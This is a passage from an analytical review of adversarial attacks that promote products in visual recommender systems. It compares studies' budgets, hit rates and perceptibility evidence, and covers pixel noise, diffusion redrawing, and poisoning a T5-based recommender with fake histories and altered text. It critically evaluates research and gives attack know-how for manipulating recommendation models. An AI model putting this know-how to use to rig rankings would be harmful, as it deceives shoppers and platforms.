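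Comparing the attacked models with each other avoids relying on the suspicious baseline. For VBPR on Amazon Men, the number of sandals ranged from 0.57 to 1.57 with the ordinary extractor, but only from 0.59 to 0.67 with standard adversarial training and from 0.56 to 0.64 with free adversarial training. With both hardened extractors, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the largest feature loss and the most sandals, so it may have had a small real effect. This comparison suggests that hardening the extractor removed most of the benefit of PGD, which is nearly the opposite of the researchers' conclusion.

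This wouldn't make hardened extractors safe in general. The attacks targeted a label, and their largest pixel budget was only twice the one used in the adversarial training. An attacker who targeted the recommender's score or used a larger budget might do better. The same baseline problem also undermines the study's claim that hardened extractors can improve overall accuracy, because that claim rests on the two unusually accurate VBPR models.

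### Recommenders that use photos differently

The group's 2021 paper, *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation Against Adversarial Manipulation of Images* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues), examined how well adversarial training protects visual recommenders against attacks such as FGSM, according to *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023). The group's extended results cover 156 combinations and add two recommenders, Attentive Collaborative Filtering (ACF) and DVBPR. The ranking tests used a budget of 4 for FGSM and PGD.

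ACF hardly responded to the attacks. With the ordinary extractor, the altered category gained an average of only 0.8%, compared with 45% for VBPR. The researchers linked this to ACF's use of detailed feature maps and of the products each user chose before. The scoring formula supports the second explanation:

$$\hat{x}_{u,i} = (p_u + v_u) \cdot q_i$$

Here $p_u$ describes the user and $q_i$ the product, both learned from behaviour. The term $v_u$ adds information from the user's earlier choices, and the photos of those products help determine how much each choice counts. The photo of the product being ranked doesn't appear in the formula. Altering a sandal's photo can therefore affect a score mainly through users who have already chosen that sandal, or indirectly through retraining. This protects against altered photos but gives up the main advantage of a visual recommender, which is the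 ability to score a new product from its photo.

The researchers assumed that an attacker couldn't access DVBPR's extractor, so they computed the changes on ResNet50, but the effects mostly didn't carry over to DVBPR. After PGD, the most effective attack on VBPR, the altered category lost places on all three datasets, about 20% on Amazon Men and Tradesy and 5% on Amazon Women. The attacker's best result was a 16% gain, from the Carlini-Wagner attack on Amazon Women.

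The group marked many of these changes as statistically significant, including the drops, but they retrained DVBPR after each attack as well, so the differences may come from the training runs. A gain of 16% from one run is weak evidence of an effect when other attacks on the same recommender were followed by losses of 20%. Liu and Larson's insider attack on DVBPR avoids both problems because the attacker knows the model and the recommender stays the same before and after the attack.

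## How the effect on rankings grows with the size of the change

Liu and Larson changed only the photos, not the recommenders, so their results can show how much a given amount of change raises an item in the rankings. They tested 1,000 new items in each of two datasets, Amazon men's clothing and Tradesy.

Their three attackers aim at different things. The insider uses every user's visual taste, $\theta_u$, to raise the item's total score. With $f(x+\delta)$ for the features of the altered photo, the insider looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

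$$\text{VBPR: } \max_\delta \sum_u \theta_u \cdot \mathbf{E} f(x+\delta) \qquad\qquad \text{DVBPR: } \max_\delta \sum_u \exp\left(\theta_u \cdot f(x+\delta)\right)$$

The exponential makes the attack on DVBPR concentrate on users who already score the item highly. Raising a score from 6 to 7 adds about 55 times as much to the total as raising one from 2 to 3. The sum for VBPR weights all users equally, so that attack favours changes that suit the average taste.

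The expert picks a popular product, the hook, and makes the features of their own photo as similar to the hook's as the budget allows:

$$\min_\delta \left\| f(x+\delta) - f(x_{\text{hook}}) \right\|_2$$

The merchant pastes a picture of another item, the hook, into the product photo. The hook was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy.

The table shows the average share of users who had the new item in their top 5.

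| Dataset | Recommender | Original photo | Insider, ε = 32 | Expert, ε = 32 | Merchant's composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AlexRank | 0.11% | 83.0% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| Amazon | VBPR | 0.17% | 26.8% | 1.50% | 0.27% |
| Amazon | DVBPR | 0.10% | 72.1% | 6.46% | 1.81% |
| Tradesy | AlexRank | 0.03% | 94.0% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Tradesy | VBPR | 0.22% | 7.8% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Tradesy | DVBPR | 0.11% | 27.1% | 3.84% | 0.05% |

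Liu and Larson wrote that the insider's attack increased the number of users with the average item in their top 5 from 35 to more than 20,000. The second figure fits Amazon, where the average across the three recommenders is about 20,800 of 34,244 users. Based on the published hit rates, the starting number on Amazon was about 43 rather than 35, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. On Tradesy, the average rose from about 41 users to 14,600.

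The insider's results are best read as an upper limit. Liu and Larson called this attacker "not particularly realistic", since few sellers could obtain a platform's data on every user. The expert is more plausible but gained far less. In the expert's best case, DVBPR on Amazon, the average item appeared in about 2,200 users' top 5 lists, up from about 34. The choice of hook also mattered, because resembling an item that rarely reached anyone's top 5, like the grey coat, couldn't lift another item very far.

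### Results at budgets of 4, 8 and 16

Liu and Larson repeated the insider's and expert's attacks at smaller budgets on 100 of the new items in each dataset.

| Attack | Dataset | Recommender | Original photo | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Amazon | AlexRank | 0.23% | 78.6% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Insider | Amazon | VBPR | 0.18% | 29.3% | 31.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
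| Insider | Amazon | DVBPR | 0.07% | 0.49% | 3.91% | 37.1% | 70.4% |
| Insider | Tradesy | AlexRank | 0.54% | 92.8% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Insider | Tradesy | VBPR | 0.25% | 7.34% | 7.55% | 8.15% | 8.42% |
| Insider | Tradesy | DVBPR | 0.18% | 0.15% | 1.94% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| Expert | Amazon | AlexRank | 0.23% | 0.36% | 0.35% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Expert | Amazon | VBPR | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.75% | 1.35% | 1.67% |
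| Expert | Amazon | DVBPR | 0.07% | 0.21% | 0.88% | 3.13% | 5.54% |
| Expert | Tradesy | AlexRank | 0.54% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Expert | Tradesy | VBPR | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Expert | Tradesy | DVBPR | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.76% | 2.91% | 3.97% |

Against AlexRank and VBPR, the insider got most of the gain from the smallest budget. On Amazon, a budget of 4 produced 95% as much gain as a budget of 32 with AlexRank, and 81% as much with VBPR. But with DVBPR, a budget of 4 produced less than 1% of the full gain, a budget of 8 about 5%, and a budget of 16 about half.

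Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers ran the attacks. The insider's attack moved pixel values in steps about ten times smaller for AlexRank and VBPR than for DVBPR. If the attack stopped before the changes came near 32 levels, raising the limit from 4 to 32 would have had little effect. Liu and Larson didn't report how far the pixel values moved, so the pixels in photos labelled ε = 32 may have changed by less than 32 levels. This uncertainty doesn't affect the strong results at ε = 4.

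The small percentages in this table are unreliable because they come from only 100 items, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are weak evidence. On Tradesy, AlexRank placed the unaltered items in 0.54% of top 5 lists in this subset but in only 0.03% over all 1,000 items. The expert's attack on VBPR lowered the hit rate in the Tradesy subset at every budget but raised it in the full set.

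Liu and Larson also found signs that recommenders are more vulnerable when they represent each user and photo with fewer numbers. The relation between the size of the allowed change and a product's rise in the rankings may therefore depend on this ordinary design setting, even within one kind of recommender.

### Does promotion need a highly noticeable change?

Liu and Larson concluded that an attack can succeed without a highly noticeable change to the photo. They based this on the table of hit rates and a figure showing one product at each budget. They didn't test whether viewers noticed the changes.

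The claim holds for the insider against AlexRank and VBPR if a change of 4 levels isn't highly noticeable. That seems reasonable, since about half of Sen and colleagues' participants didn't notice FGSM noise at that level, even though they were looking for it. But the other half did notice it, so this result doesn't show that the change is imperceptible.

The claim is much harder to support for the expert. At ε = 4, the largest gain in any of the six combinations of dataset and recommender was 0.14 percentage points, or about 48 of Amazon's 34,244 users, and the hit rate fell in three combinations. At ε = 8, the expert gained about 280 users with DVBPR and about 195 with VBPR on Amazon. At ε = 32, where Liu and Larson accepted that changes can become visible, the gain with DVBPR was about 1,870 users. A realistic attacker therefore needed a larger change to get a large effect, at least with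 these hooks.

A gain of 200 or 300 users could still be worthwhile for a seller, especially if the item is new and almost nobody would otherwise see it. Moderators may miss visible noise, but Liu and Larson acknowledged that shoppers might avoid products with poor-looking photos, in which case attackers would have to use weaker changes.

### A visible change that looks like advertising

The merchant's composite image has no limit on how much its pixels can change, because the merchant isn't trying to hide the edit. In Liu and Larson's example, a photo of a pair of shoes has jeans pasted in on the right, with a caption about matching the two. A shopper would see the addition at once but might take it for a styling suggestion.

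The composite raised the hit rate in four of the six combinations and lowered it in the other two, both on Tradesy. Its largest gain was with DVBPR on Amazon, where it put the average item in about 580 more users' top 5 lists. That is roughly twice the expert's gain there with a budget of 8, and the merchant needed no knowledge of the feature extractor. With VBPR on Amazon, the composite added only about 34 users.

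If a visible change to the picture moves an item as far in the rankings as a faint perturbation does, the perturbation is useful to a seller only where the visible change would be unacceptable, for example on a platform that requires one product per photo. The result shows that a recommender can be manipulated through images even if it resists every small pixel change.

### AMR and compression as defences

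AMR, which Tang and colleagues trained to tolerate changes in image features, did worse than VBPR against the insider. The attack put the average item in the top 5 for 75% of users on Amazon and 29% on Tradesy, compared with 27% and 8% for VBPR. Against the expert, the two recommenders were about equally vulnerable. This may not be a fair test of AMR, because Liu and Larson describe a version that alters the recommender's parameters during training, whereas Tang and colleagues altered the image features.

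Liu and Larson then tested two defences, JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, at increasing strengths on the 100-item subset. They looked for the strength at which an altered item's hit rate fell to or below that of an ordinary new item. For the insider, they found one in only one of the 12 combinations of dataset, recommender and defence, compared with eight of 12 for the expert. At the highest strengths, a photo retains so little detail that it would be of little use to a recommender.

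These tests apparently used the default budget of ε = 32, so they don't establish how compression affects fainter changes. Compression may work better against the perturbations that people are least likely to see, since it worked best against the faintest attacks in Dziugaite and colleagues' experiment. A compression test at ε = 4 would be more informative about claims of invisibility than one at ε = 32.

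### A limit set by the look of white backgrounds

Cohen and colleagues limited the change differently, by altering the photo in steps. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 1 level, so after 20 steps no value has changed by more than 20 levels. Average SSIM against the original was 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. They described the degradation as noticeable after 20 steps, so they limited the attack to 20.

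Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen that limit by eye. In the preprint, they explained that noise on the solid white backgrounds began to show as an unnatural texture beyond 20 steps. The SSIM values don't explain the choice, because the score falls by 0.035 over the first ten steps, 0.023 over the next ten and 0.028 over the ten after that, with no sudden drop at 20. The researchers called the changes "human-imperceptible" but didn't ask anyone else to look at the images.

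A rough calculation suggests that viewers might see the noise earlier. If white background fills 60% of a photo and accounts for all of the loss in SSIM, an average of 0.942 means a score of about 0.90 in the background. By the SSIM formula, that corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 grey levels. After 10 steps, the standard deviation would be about 1.9. Both values are close to the level at which Sen and colleagues' median participant noticed PGD noise on a photo of a macaw, though the comparison is loose. Still, an average SSIM of 0.942 is not good evidence that the background looks clean.

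The ranking gains at this limit were large. Cohen and colleagues took 100 random user-item pairs and altered each item's photo to push the item up that user's list. Before the attack, almost none of the items would have been near the top. The table shows how often the item reached the user's top 20 afterwards. DeepStyle is a recommender that also considers each item's category.

| What the attacker could see | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
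|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the recommender's parameters | 91% | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| The item's scores | 58% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| The item's rank | 53% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

More knowledge generally helped the attacker, but seeing the exact scores was hardly better than seeing the rank. The 50% for electronics with VBPR is an exception, because the attacker did better there with only the top 1% of the ranking than with all of it. The paper doesn't explain this, and with 100 pairs the gap looks too large to be chance.

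The electronics results also show that images can leave a recommender open to attack even when they add little to its accuracy. Adding images improved VBPR's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing. Yet an attacker who could see only an electronics item's rank got it into the top 20 for more than a quarter of the targeted users.

Smaller changes also worked when an attacker could see an item's rank and tested more versions of the photo at each step. For clothing with VBPR, this attack reached a hit rate of about 50% after 8 steps. Items that already ranked fairly high for the user needed fewer steps, but even items that started below 100,000th place usually reached the top of the list within 20 steps.

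These hit rates are much higher than the expert's in Liu and Larson's experiment, mainly because Cohen and colleagues altered each photo for one user. A platform shows everybody the same photo, so a seller would usually need one version that works for many people. When Cohen and colleagues attacked the whole population, with only the top 1% of the ranking visible, the item reached the top 20 for around 1.6% of users. If that share held for all 127,055 users in the clothing data, the item would reach the top 20 for about 2,000 people. Targeting buyers of one particular item worked better than targeting everyone but worse than targeting a single user.

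### A compromise budget of 16

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2025) reports tests of a network that removes adversarial noise from photos and another that detects it. The researchers "handpicked" a budget of 16 for the main experiments as a compromise between a strong attack and a change that people wouldn't notice. They reasoned that imperceptible changes may be too weak to do much. That reasoning fits Liu and Larson's results for DVBPR but not the insider's results for VBPR, the recommender the study mainly used. The researchers also relied on their own view of the images when choosing the budget and didn't test it with viewers.

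The main experiments measured how much the attacks reduced the recommender's accuracy, rather than how well they promoted products. For each user, the recommender ranked one item the user had chosen against 100 others. On Amazon men's clothing, VBPR put the chosen item in the top 10 for 42.6% of users with clean photos, 2.9% after the FGSM attack and none after the PGD attack. Random ranking would achieve about 10%, so the attacks must have pushed the chosen items down and others up. They could do this because they altered the photos of both, which an individual seller can't do.

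A smaller experiment tested promotion at several budgets. The next table shows the average rise in an item's score with VBPR on Amazon men's clothing. The class attacks are meant to make a classifier label the product as a more popular type, as Di Noia and colleagues did in *TAaMR*.

| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 16, after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.24 | 2.87 | 4.25 | 7.13 | 0.12 |
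| Expert | 1.19 | 2.83 | 5.30 | 8.03 | 0.12 |
| Class attack, FGSM | 2.57 | 3.98 | 6.38 | 10.57 | 0.33 |
| Class attack, PGD | 3.13 | 4.24 | 7.37 | 11.67 | 0.98 |

Scores rose with the budget in every case, but less than proportionally. An eightfold increase multiplied the effect by 3.7 to 6.8. These figures are prediction shifts, which don't measure whether the items reached anyone's top 5.

The order of the attacks is also open to doubt. The insider's attack directly maximises the total score over all users, so at a given budget it should raise the average score at least as much as any other attack. Both class attacks raised it more at every budget, which suggests that the insider's attack stopped well short of its best result. Liu and Larson found the opposite order when they compared hit rates. In their test with VBPR on Amazon, a class attack raised HR@5 by 0.14 percentage points with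 FGSM and lowered it by 0.11 with PGD, while the insider's attack raised it by almost 27 percentage points.

The detector's results show that a program can easily find a change that looks faint to people. The researchers tested the detector on sets in which about half of the photos were altered.

| Dataset | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon men's clothing | 88.3% correct | 94.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
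| Amazon fashion | 95.2% correct | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

A real catalogue would contain far fewer altered photos. Suppose the detector is right 94.6% of the time for both altered and unaltered photos, and 100 out of 100,000 uploads are altered. It would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 5,400 unaltered photos. The platform would need another check to separate the two, and if the changes are hard to see, looking at the flagged photos wouldn't show which were altered.

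### One level of change on a live shopping site

All of these experiments used recommenders that the researchers trained themselves. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested two live commercial image search services, which are not recommenders. These were JD SnapShop, which lets shoppers at the Chinese retailer JD upload a photo to find similar products, and Microsoft's Bing Visual Search. The researchers altered only the photo used to search, not the product photos in the catalogue.

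The goal was to rearrange the top results into an order chosen in advance. Each pair of results scored +1 if the two appeared in the chosen order, and −1 if they didn't or if either had disappeared from the visible results. The final score is the average over all pairs. Because the chosen order was random, about 50% of the pairs would be in that order with an unaltered photo.

On JD, changing each pixel value by at most 1 level put about 70% of pairs in the chosen order when the attack targeted the top 5 products, averaged over 204 attempts. The share dropped to 59% for the top 10 products and 52% for the top 25. A change of 1 level had less effect on Bing, possibly because Bing processes uploaded photos differently. Changes of up to 8 levels put 73% of pairs in the chosen order on Bing for the top 5, but did no better than chance for the top 25.

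A change of 1 level is the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, so it would probably be very hard to see, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test this with viewers. Their result is good evidence that a commercial image-processing system can respond to changes this small, but much weaker evidence about promotion. The top results of an image search probably have similar scores, so a small change in score may be enough to swap them, whereas a new product usually starts far from the top.

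The attack also benefited from trying many versions of a photo and keeping what worked. In a laboratory test with 50 visible results, the best of up to 1,000 random noise patterns with a budget of 2 put 59% of the pairs among the top 5 results in the chosen order. The guided search that Zhou and colleagues used on the live sites reached 62%. So most of the gain in that setting didn't require a carefully calculated pattern.

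Larger changes made the attack on JD less effective. Above 2 levels, the target products tended to drop out of the visible results because the altered photo no longer resembled them closely enough. The effect on a ranking therefore doesn't always grow with the size of the change. An attacker who wants to rearrange the top results without losing any of them may do best with a very small change.

### The experiments side by side

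The next table lists the main results by budget, including Anelli and colleagues' sandal experiment. The effects in the last column aren't on a common scale because Liu and Larson counted all users, Cohen and colleagues counted one targeted user per photo, and Anelli and colleagues counted places for a whole category after retraining.

| Study and attack | Budget ε | Evidence about visibility | Viewers tested? | Effect on ranking |
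|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, JD image search | 1 | The budget only | No | 70% of pairs in the top 5 in the chosen order, against 50% by chance |
| Liu and Larson, insider, VBPR, Amazon | 4 | Sample images | No | In the top 5 for 29% of users, up from 0.2% |
| Liu and Larson, expert, DVBPR, Amazon | 4 | Sample images | No | In the top 5 for 0.2% of users, up from 0.1% |
| Anelli and colleagues, PGD, VBPR, Amazon Men | 8 | Average LPIPS of 0.007 from a fine-tuned network | No | 1.57 sandals in the average top 20, up from 0.64 |
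| Liu and Larson, expert, DVBPR, Amazon | 8 | Sample images | No | In the top 5 for 0.9% of users, up from 0.1% |
| *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, expert, VBPR | 16 | Researchers' own judgement | No | Average score up by 5.3, with no hit rate reported |
| Cohen and colleagues, item's rank visible, VBPR, clothing | 20 | Average SSIM of 0.942, and researchers' own judgement | No | In the top 20 for 53% of targeted users, up from about zero |
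| Liu and Larson, expert, DVBPR, Amazon | 32 | Sample images, with changes that can be visible | No | In the top 5 for 5.5% of users, up from 0.1% |

Liu and Larson released their code, as did Cohen and colleagues, so another team could recreate the altered photos at each allowed level of change and show them to people in a forced-choice test. Measuring rankings and detection on the same image files would show how far an item can climb before people start to notice the change.

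## Changes designed to look natural, and recommenders that combine images with text

Most of the attacks described so far add noise to a photo and limit how much each pixel can change. Researchers have also tried changing a photo's colours and textures, or having an image generator redraw it, so that the result looks like a real photo. An early example is *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (2021), which describes fooling image classifiers by changing a photo's style, for example with more vivid colours or sharper outlines. According to the abstract, the style changes are imperceptible and the images look more natural than those from earlier attacks that had no pixel limit.

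An altered photo can look natural without looking the same as the original. Suppose a seller edits a photo of a tan sandal to make it slightly redder. A moderator who has never seen the original would find nothing wrong, but anyone comparing the two photos might spot the change. The new photo may also misrepresent the product, since buyers will still receive a tan sandal.

To support a claim that altered photos look natural, researchers need to show people photos one at a time and ask whether each has been altered. The recolouring and image-generating attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study all failed this kind of test.

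### FID compares collections of images

LPIPS and SSIM compare an altered photo with its own original. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares two whole collections of images. A program extracts 2,048 features from every image with a classifier called Inception, then calculates each feature's average and how the features vary together. If the two collections have averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, then

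$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b - 2(\Sigma_a \Sigma_b)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the collections are more alike. People who build image generators use it to check whether generated images resemble real ones as a group.

FID doesn't depend on which altored photo belongs to which original. If a shop shuffled its photos of 100 different sandals among their listings, FID would be exactly 0 because the collection would be unchanged. Every picture would still be a genuine product photo, but nearly every listing would show the wrong sandal, and comparing each listing's old and new photos with LPIPS or SSIM would show large differences.

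The same thing happens with a single feature, for which FID is just the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations:

| Collection | Feature values of four photos | Mean squared change per photo | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | |
| Photos shuffled | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Every photo shifted slightly | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |

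Shuffling changed the individual photos more but got the better FID score. FID can therefore support the claim that altered photos look like ordinary product photos as a group, but not that each one looks like its original. Because FID is only a metric, people still need to confirm even the first claim.

### Redrawing a photo with a diffusion model

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* that earlier attacks visibly distorted photos. Their attack, IPDGI, uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Given a photo with added noise, such a model removes the noise step by step and fills in plausible detail.

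The attack first groups the catalogue's photos by their features and finds the most popular product in the same group as the product it is promoting. It then computes a perturbation that moves the promoted photo's features towards those of the popular product, much as Liu and Larson's expert did, and mixes the perturbation into the noise that the diffusion model will remove. At each noise-removal step, a penalty on pixel differences is meant to keep the picture close to the original. Chen and colleagues intend the model to remove the distortion people would notice but leave enough of the perturbation to mislead the recommender.

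The default budget of 16 limits the perturbation made before the model redraws the photo. The finished photo can differ from the original by more than that, so this budget can't be compared with those of noise-based attacks.

Chen and colleagues trained each recommender on the original photos and swapped in the altered ones afterwards, so differences between training runs can't explain the results. They altered the photos of 112 unpopular products in Amazon Beauty (8,787 users and 1,480 products), but only 6 in Amazon Baby (6,158 users and 1,009 products). The table shows these products' exposure rates.

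| Dataset | Recommender | Top 5, before | Top 5, after | Top 20, before | Top 20, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | VBPR | 0.95% | 1.49% | 6.70% | 6.74% |
| Beauty | DVBPR | 1.53% | 1.71% | 6.39% | 6.67% |
| Beauty | AMR | 1.83% | 1.87% | 6.51% | 6.57% |
| Baby | VBPR | 1.80% | 1.87% | 6.77% | 6.97% |
| Baby | DVBPR | 1.70% | 1.80% | 6.61% | 6.96% |
| Baby | AMR | 1.57% | 1.65% | 7.10% | 7.23% |

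The rates rose in every case, but not by much. The largest gain in the top 5 rate, for VBPR on Beauty, was 0.54 percentage points (about 47 users), a relative increase of 57%. The top 10 rate there rose only from 2.70% to 2.73%, so nearly all of that gain came from products that were already in places 6 to 10. In the other five combinations, the top 5 rate rose by 0.04 to 0.18 points.

The starting rates are also surprisingly high. If the exposure rate is the average share of users who see a given product in their top 20, it must average 20/1,480, or 1.4%, across the whole Beauty catalogue. Yet the attacked products, which Chen and colleagues chose because they were unpopular, started at 6.4% to 6.7%. The rate may instead be the share of users who see at least one attacked product, in which case the gain for a single seller's product would be even smaller.

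Chen and colleagues' evidence about visibility is FID and some sample images, which they didn't test with viewers. IPDGI's FID was 14.25 on Beauty and 22.54 on Baby, against 114.55 and 265.48 for Liu and Larson's attack. The shuffled sandals show that two images can differ even when the FID is 0, although Chen and colleagues wrote that an FID of 0 would mean no difference.

The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven. Liu and Larson's attack ran with a budget of 32, twice IPDGI's default. According to Chen and colleagues, it also pulled every product towards the same popular product, while IPDGI used a different one for each group of photos. Pulling many photos towards one target shifts the average of their features and reduces their variety, and FID measures both. If Inception responds to the perturbations as the recommender's extractor does, a high FID may partly reflect that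 an attack moved the features as intended, and a very low FID may mean that the attack did little.

The score for Baby has another problem if it compares only the six altered photos with their originals. Six photos can vary in at most five independent directions, which is far too few to estimate how 2,048 features vary together. A program will still produce a score, but I would not draw any conclusions from the gap between 14.25 and 22.54.

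### Borrowed styles and users' tastes

SPAF, an attack by Yang and colleagues (2024), instead transfers the visual style of popular products to the photo of the product being promoted. In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran SPAF alongside their own new attack and argued that attacks based only on images make poor use of users' preferences.

AUV-Fusion changes a compressed version of the photo instead of its pixels. An image generator's encoder reduces a 224 × 224 pixel photo from 150,528 numbers to 3,136, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Each compressed number affects a whole patch of the picture, so changing one alters colour or texture over an area rather than adding a speck of noise. Even without an attack, the rebuilding can distort fine details such as small lettering.

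A small network computes the change from the purchase histories of 10% of users. Training rewards it for keeping the photo similar to the original, as measured by SSIM and CLIP, and for bringing the photo's features closer to the users' tastes. The attacker doesn't need to know the recommender or its feature extractor.

Ling and colleagues tested the attacks on products chosen from the ten with the fewest recorded interactions in each dataset. The table shows the average share of users who had an attacked product in their top 5 on Amazon Men and their top 20 on Tradesy. The last row shows the share random ranking would give if each product competed with 1,000 others. Liu and Larson used that number in their experiment, and Ling and colleagues used their code.

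| Attack | Amazon, top 5: VBPR | Amazon, top 5: DVBPR | Amazon, top 5: AMR | Tradesy, top 20: VBPR | Tradesy, top 20: DVBPR | Tradesy, top 20: AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.99% | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Insider | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.37% | 1.22% | 0.66% | 0.69% |
| SPAF | 0.24% | 0.06% | 0.49% | 1.37% | 0.73% | 0.76% |
| AUV-Fusion | 2.05% | 0.11% | 0.95% | 1.37% | 0.76% | 0.98% |
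| Random ranking | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

AUV-Fusion was best or roughly tied for best in all six columns, but under that assumption it beat random ranking in only two. With VBPR on Amazon, a rate of 2.05% means about 700 of 34,244 users.

The older attacks did far worse in Ling and colleagues' tests than in Liu and Larson's, where the insider attack reached 26.8% with VBPR on Amazon. The insider attack uses the recommender's learned numbers, which an attacker in Ling and colleagues' setting can't see. Ling and colleagues presumably ran it on a substitute model, so its 0.12% result is weak evidence of what a real insider could do.

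A more serious gap is that Ling and colleagues don't report hit rates for the original photos, so the gain from each attack is unknown. Their closest control uses photos that the generator rebuilt without adding an attack. With VBPR on Amazon, products with these rebuilt photos reached the top 5 for 0.82% of users, more than three times SPAF's rate. Either rebuilding a photo is enough to promote the product, or these products already ranked better than the table suggests. Only the difference between AUV-Fusion's 2.05% and this 0.82%, about 420 users, clearly comes from the attack.

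It is also doubtful how much of this comes from knowing the users. When Ling and colleagues trained the attack on Tradesy's data and used it on Amazon, without any Amazon histories, the rate was still 1.88%, so data from another site's customers was almost as useful as data from Amazon's own. Users' tastes do seem to help, since leaving them out of the training reward lowered the rate to 1.08%.

The published variation in hit rate is also odd, at ±0.32 percentage points for the rebuilt photos but only ±0.002 for the full attack. If this is the spread between products, the attack gave different products almost the same hit rate. It may therefore have replaced much of what distinguished their photos for the recommender, which would be unlikely if the change were subtle. If it is the spread between repeated runs, it shows only that the attack's results were very consistent.

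### When the recommender also reads the description

Many recommenders use a product's title or description as well as its photo. Altering only the photo may have less effect on them, because the text still describes the same product. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VENOMREC* with VIP5, a recommender built on a small language model, T5. For each product in a user's history, VIP5 receives text and a set of image features from CLIP, and T5 then generates the recommendations.

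VenomRec targets the data on which a platform trains its recommender, rather than only swapping a photo in a finished system. The attacker uses accounts they control to add altered images, altered text and made-up purchase histories to that data. The attack alternates between changing the image and the text, each time choosing the parts that matter most when the model combines the two, to bring the product closer to the bestsellers in its category.

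The researchers added the parts of the attack one at a time on Amazon clothing. The table shows the share of unaffected users whose recommendations included the promoted product after each addition.

| What the attacker changed | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Purchase histories | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| Histories and image | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Histories, image and text, separately | 7.2% | 56.2% |
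| Histories, image and text, coordinated | 11.6% | 71.7% |

Made-up histories alone account for more than a third of the final effect on the top 20. Adding the image change raised the share by 15 percentage points for the top 20 but only 2 for the top 5. These figures depend on the order in which the parts were added, because the researchers didn't publish a result for the text without the image.

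The full attack put the attacked product in the top 20 for 58% of users on the sports data and 87% on the toys data. These shares are probably not comparable with those of Liu and Larson, because VIP5 was probably ranking a short list of candidates rather than a whole catalogue. Before the attack, it put a purchase held out of training in the top 20 for 34% of users on the clothing data, which would be remarkably high for a whole catalogue.

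The results also depend heavily on how many accounts the attacker controls. Guan and colleagues got the product into the top 5 for about 3% of users when the attacker controlled 0.05% of accounts, and for 85% with 0.7% of accounts. A seller who can only change a product photo shouldn't expect similar results.

Attacks on the image alone were weaker but still had some effect. Guan and colleagues ran both of Liu and Larson's attacks, and the expert attack put the product in the top 20 for 13% of users on clothing and 32% on toys. On clothing, an old attack that adds random purchases did equally well without changing any image. The text seems to limit what an altered image can achieve, but Guan and colleagues didn't confirm this by testing the same recommender without text.

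### A small change in features is not a small change in a photo

Guan and colleagues keep each image feature within a distance ε of its original value, and say this limit makes the change visually inconspicuous. But the limit applies to features rather than pixels, and the experiments used features that CLIP had extracted in advance. If the researchers altered only these features, there was no altered photo to look at.

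Limiting how much a photo's features change doesn't keep the photo looking the same. Two photos that look very different can have similar features, and there may be no photo that produces a given set of altered features. An attacker would still have to find pixels that produce those features and then show that people don't notice the difference.

VenomRec's FID was between 37 and 43 on the three datasets. Guan and colleagues call this low, but it is roughly two to three times IPDGI's. If no altered photos existed, those scores can only measure the features. The evidence about the text is easier to interpret, since more than 90% of the words stayed the same by a common overlap measure, though changing one word in ten can still make a product description read quite differently.

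Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, also use the word "imperceptibly" for changes to features. Their aim is to defend recommenders that combine images and text. They assume that an attacker tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathrm{sigmoid}(y_{u,i} - y_{u,K})$$

where $y_{u,i}$ is the promoted product's score for user $u$ and $y_{u,K}$ is the score of the product in place $K$. The sigmoid function turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the promoted product is well ahead. The result is a smooth stand-in for the hit rate, so this target is much closer to what a seller wants than a classifier's label is.

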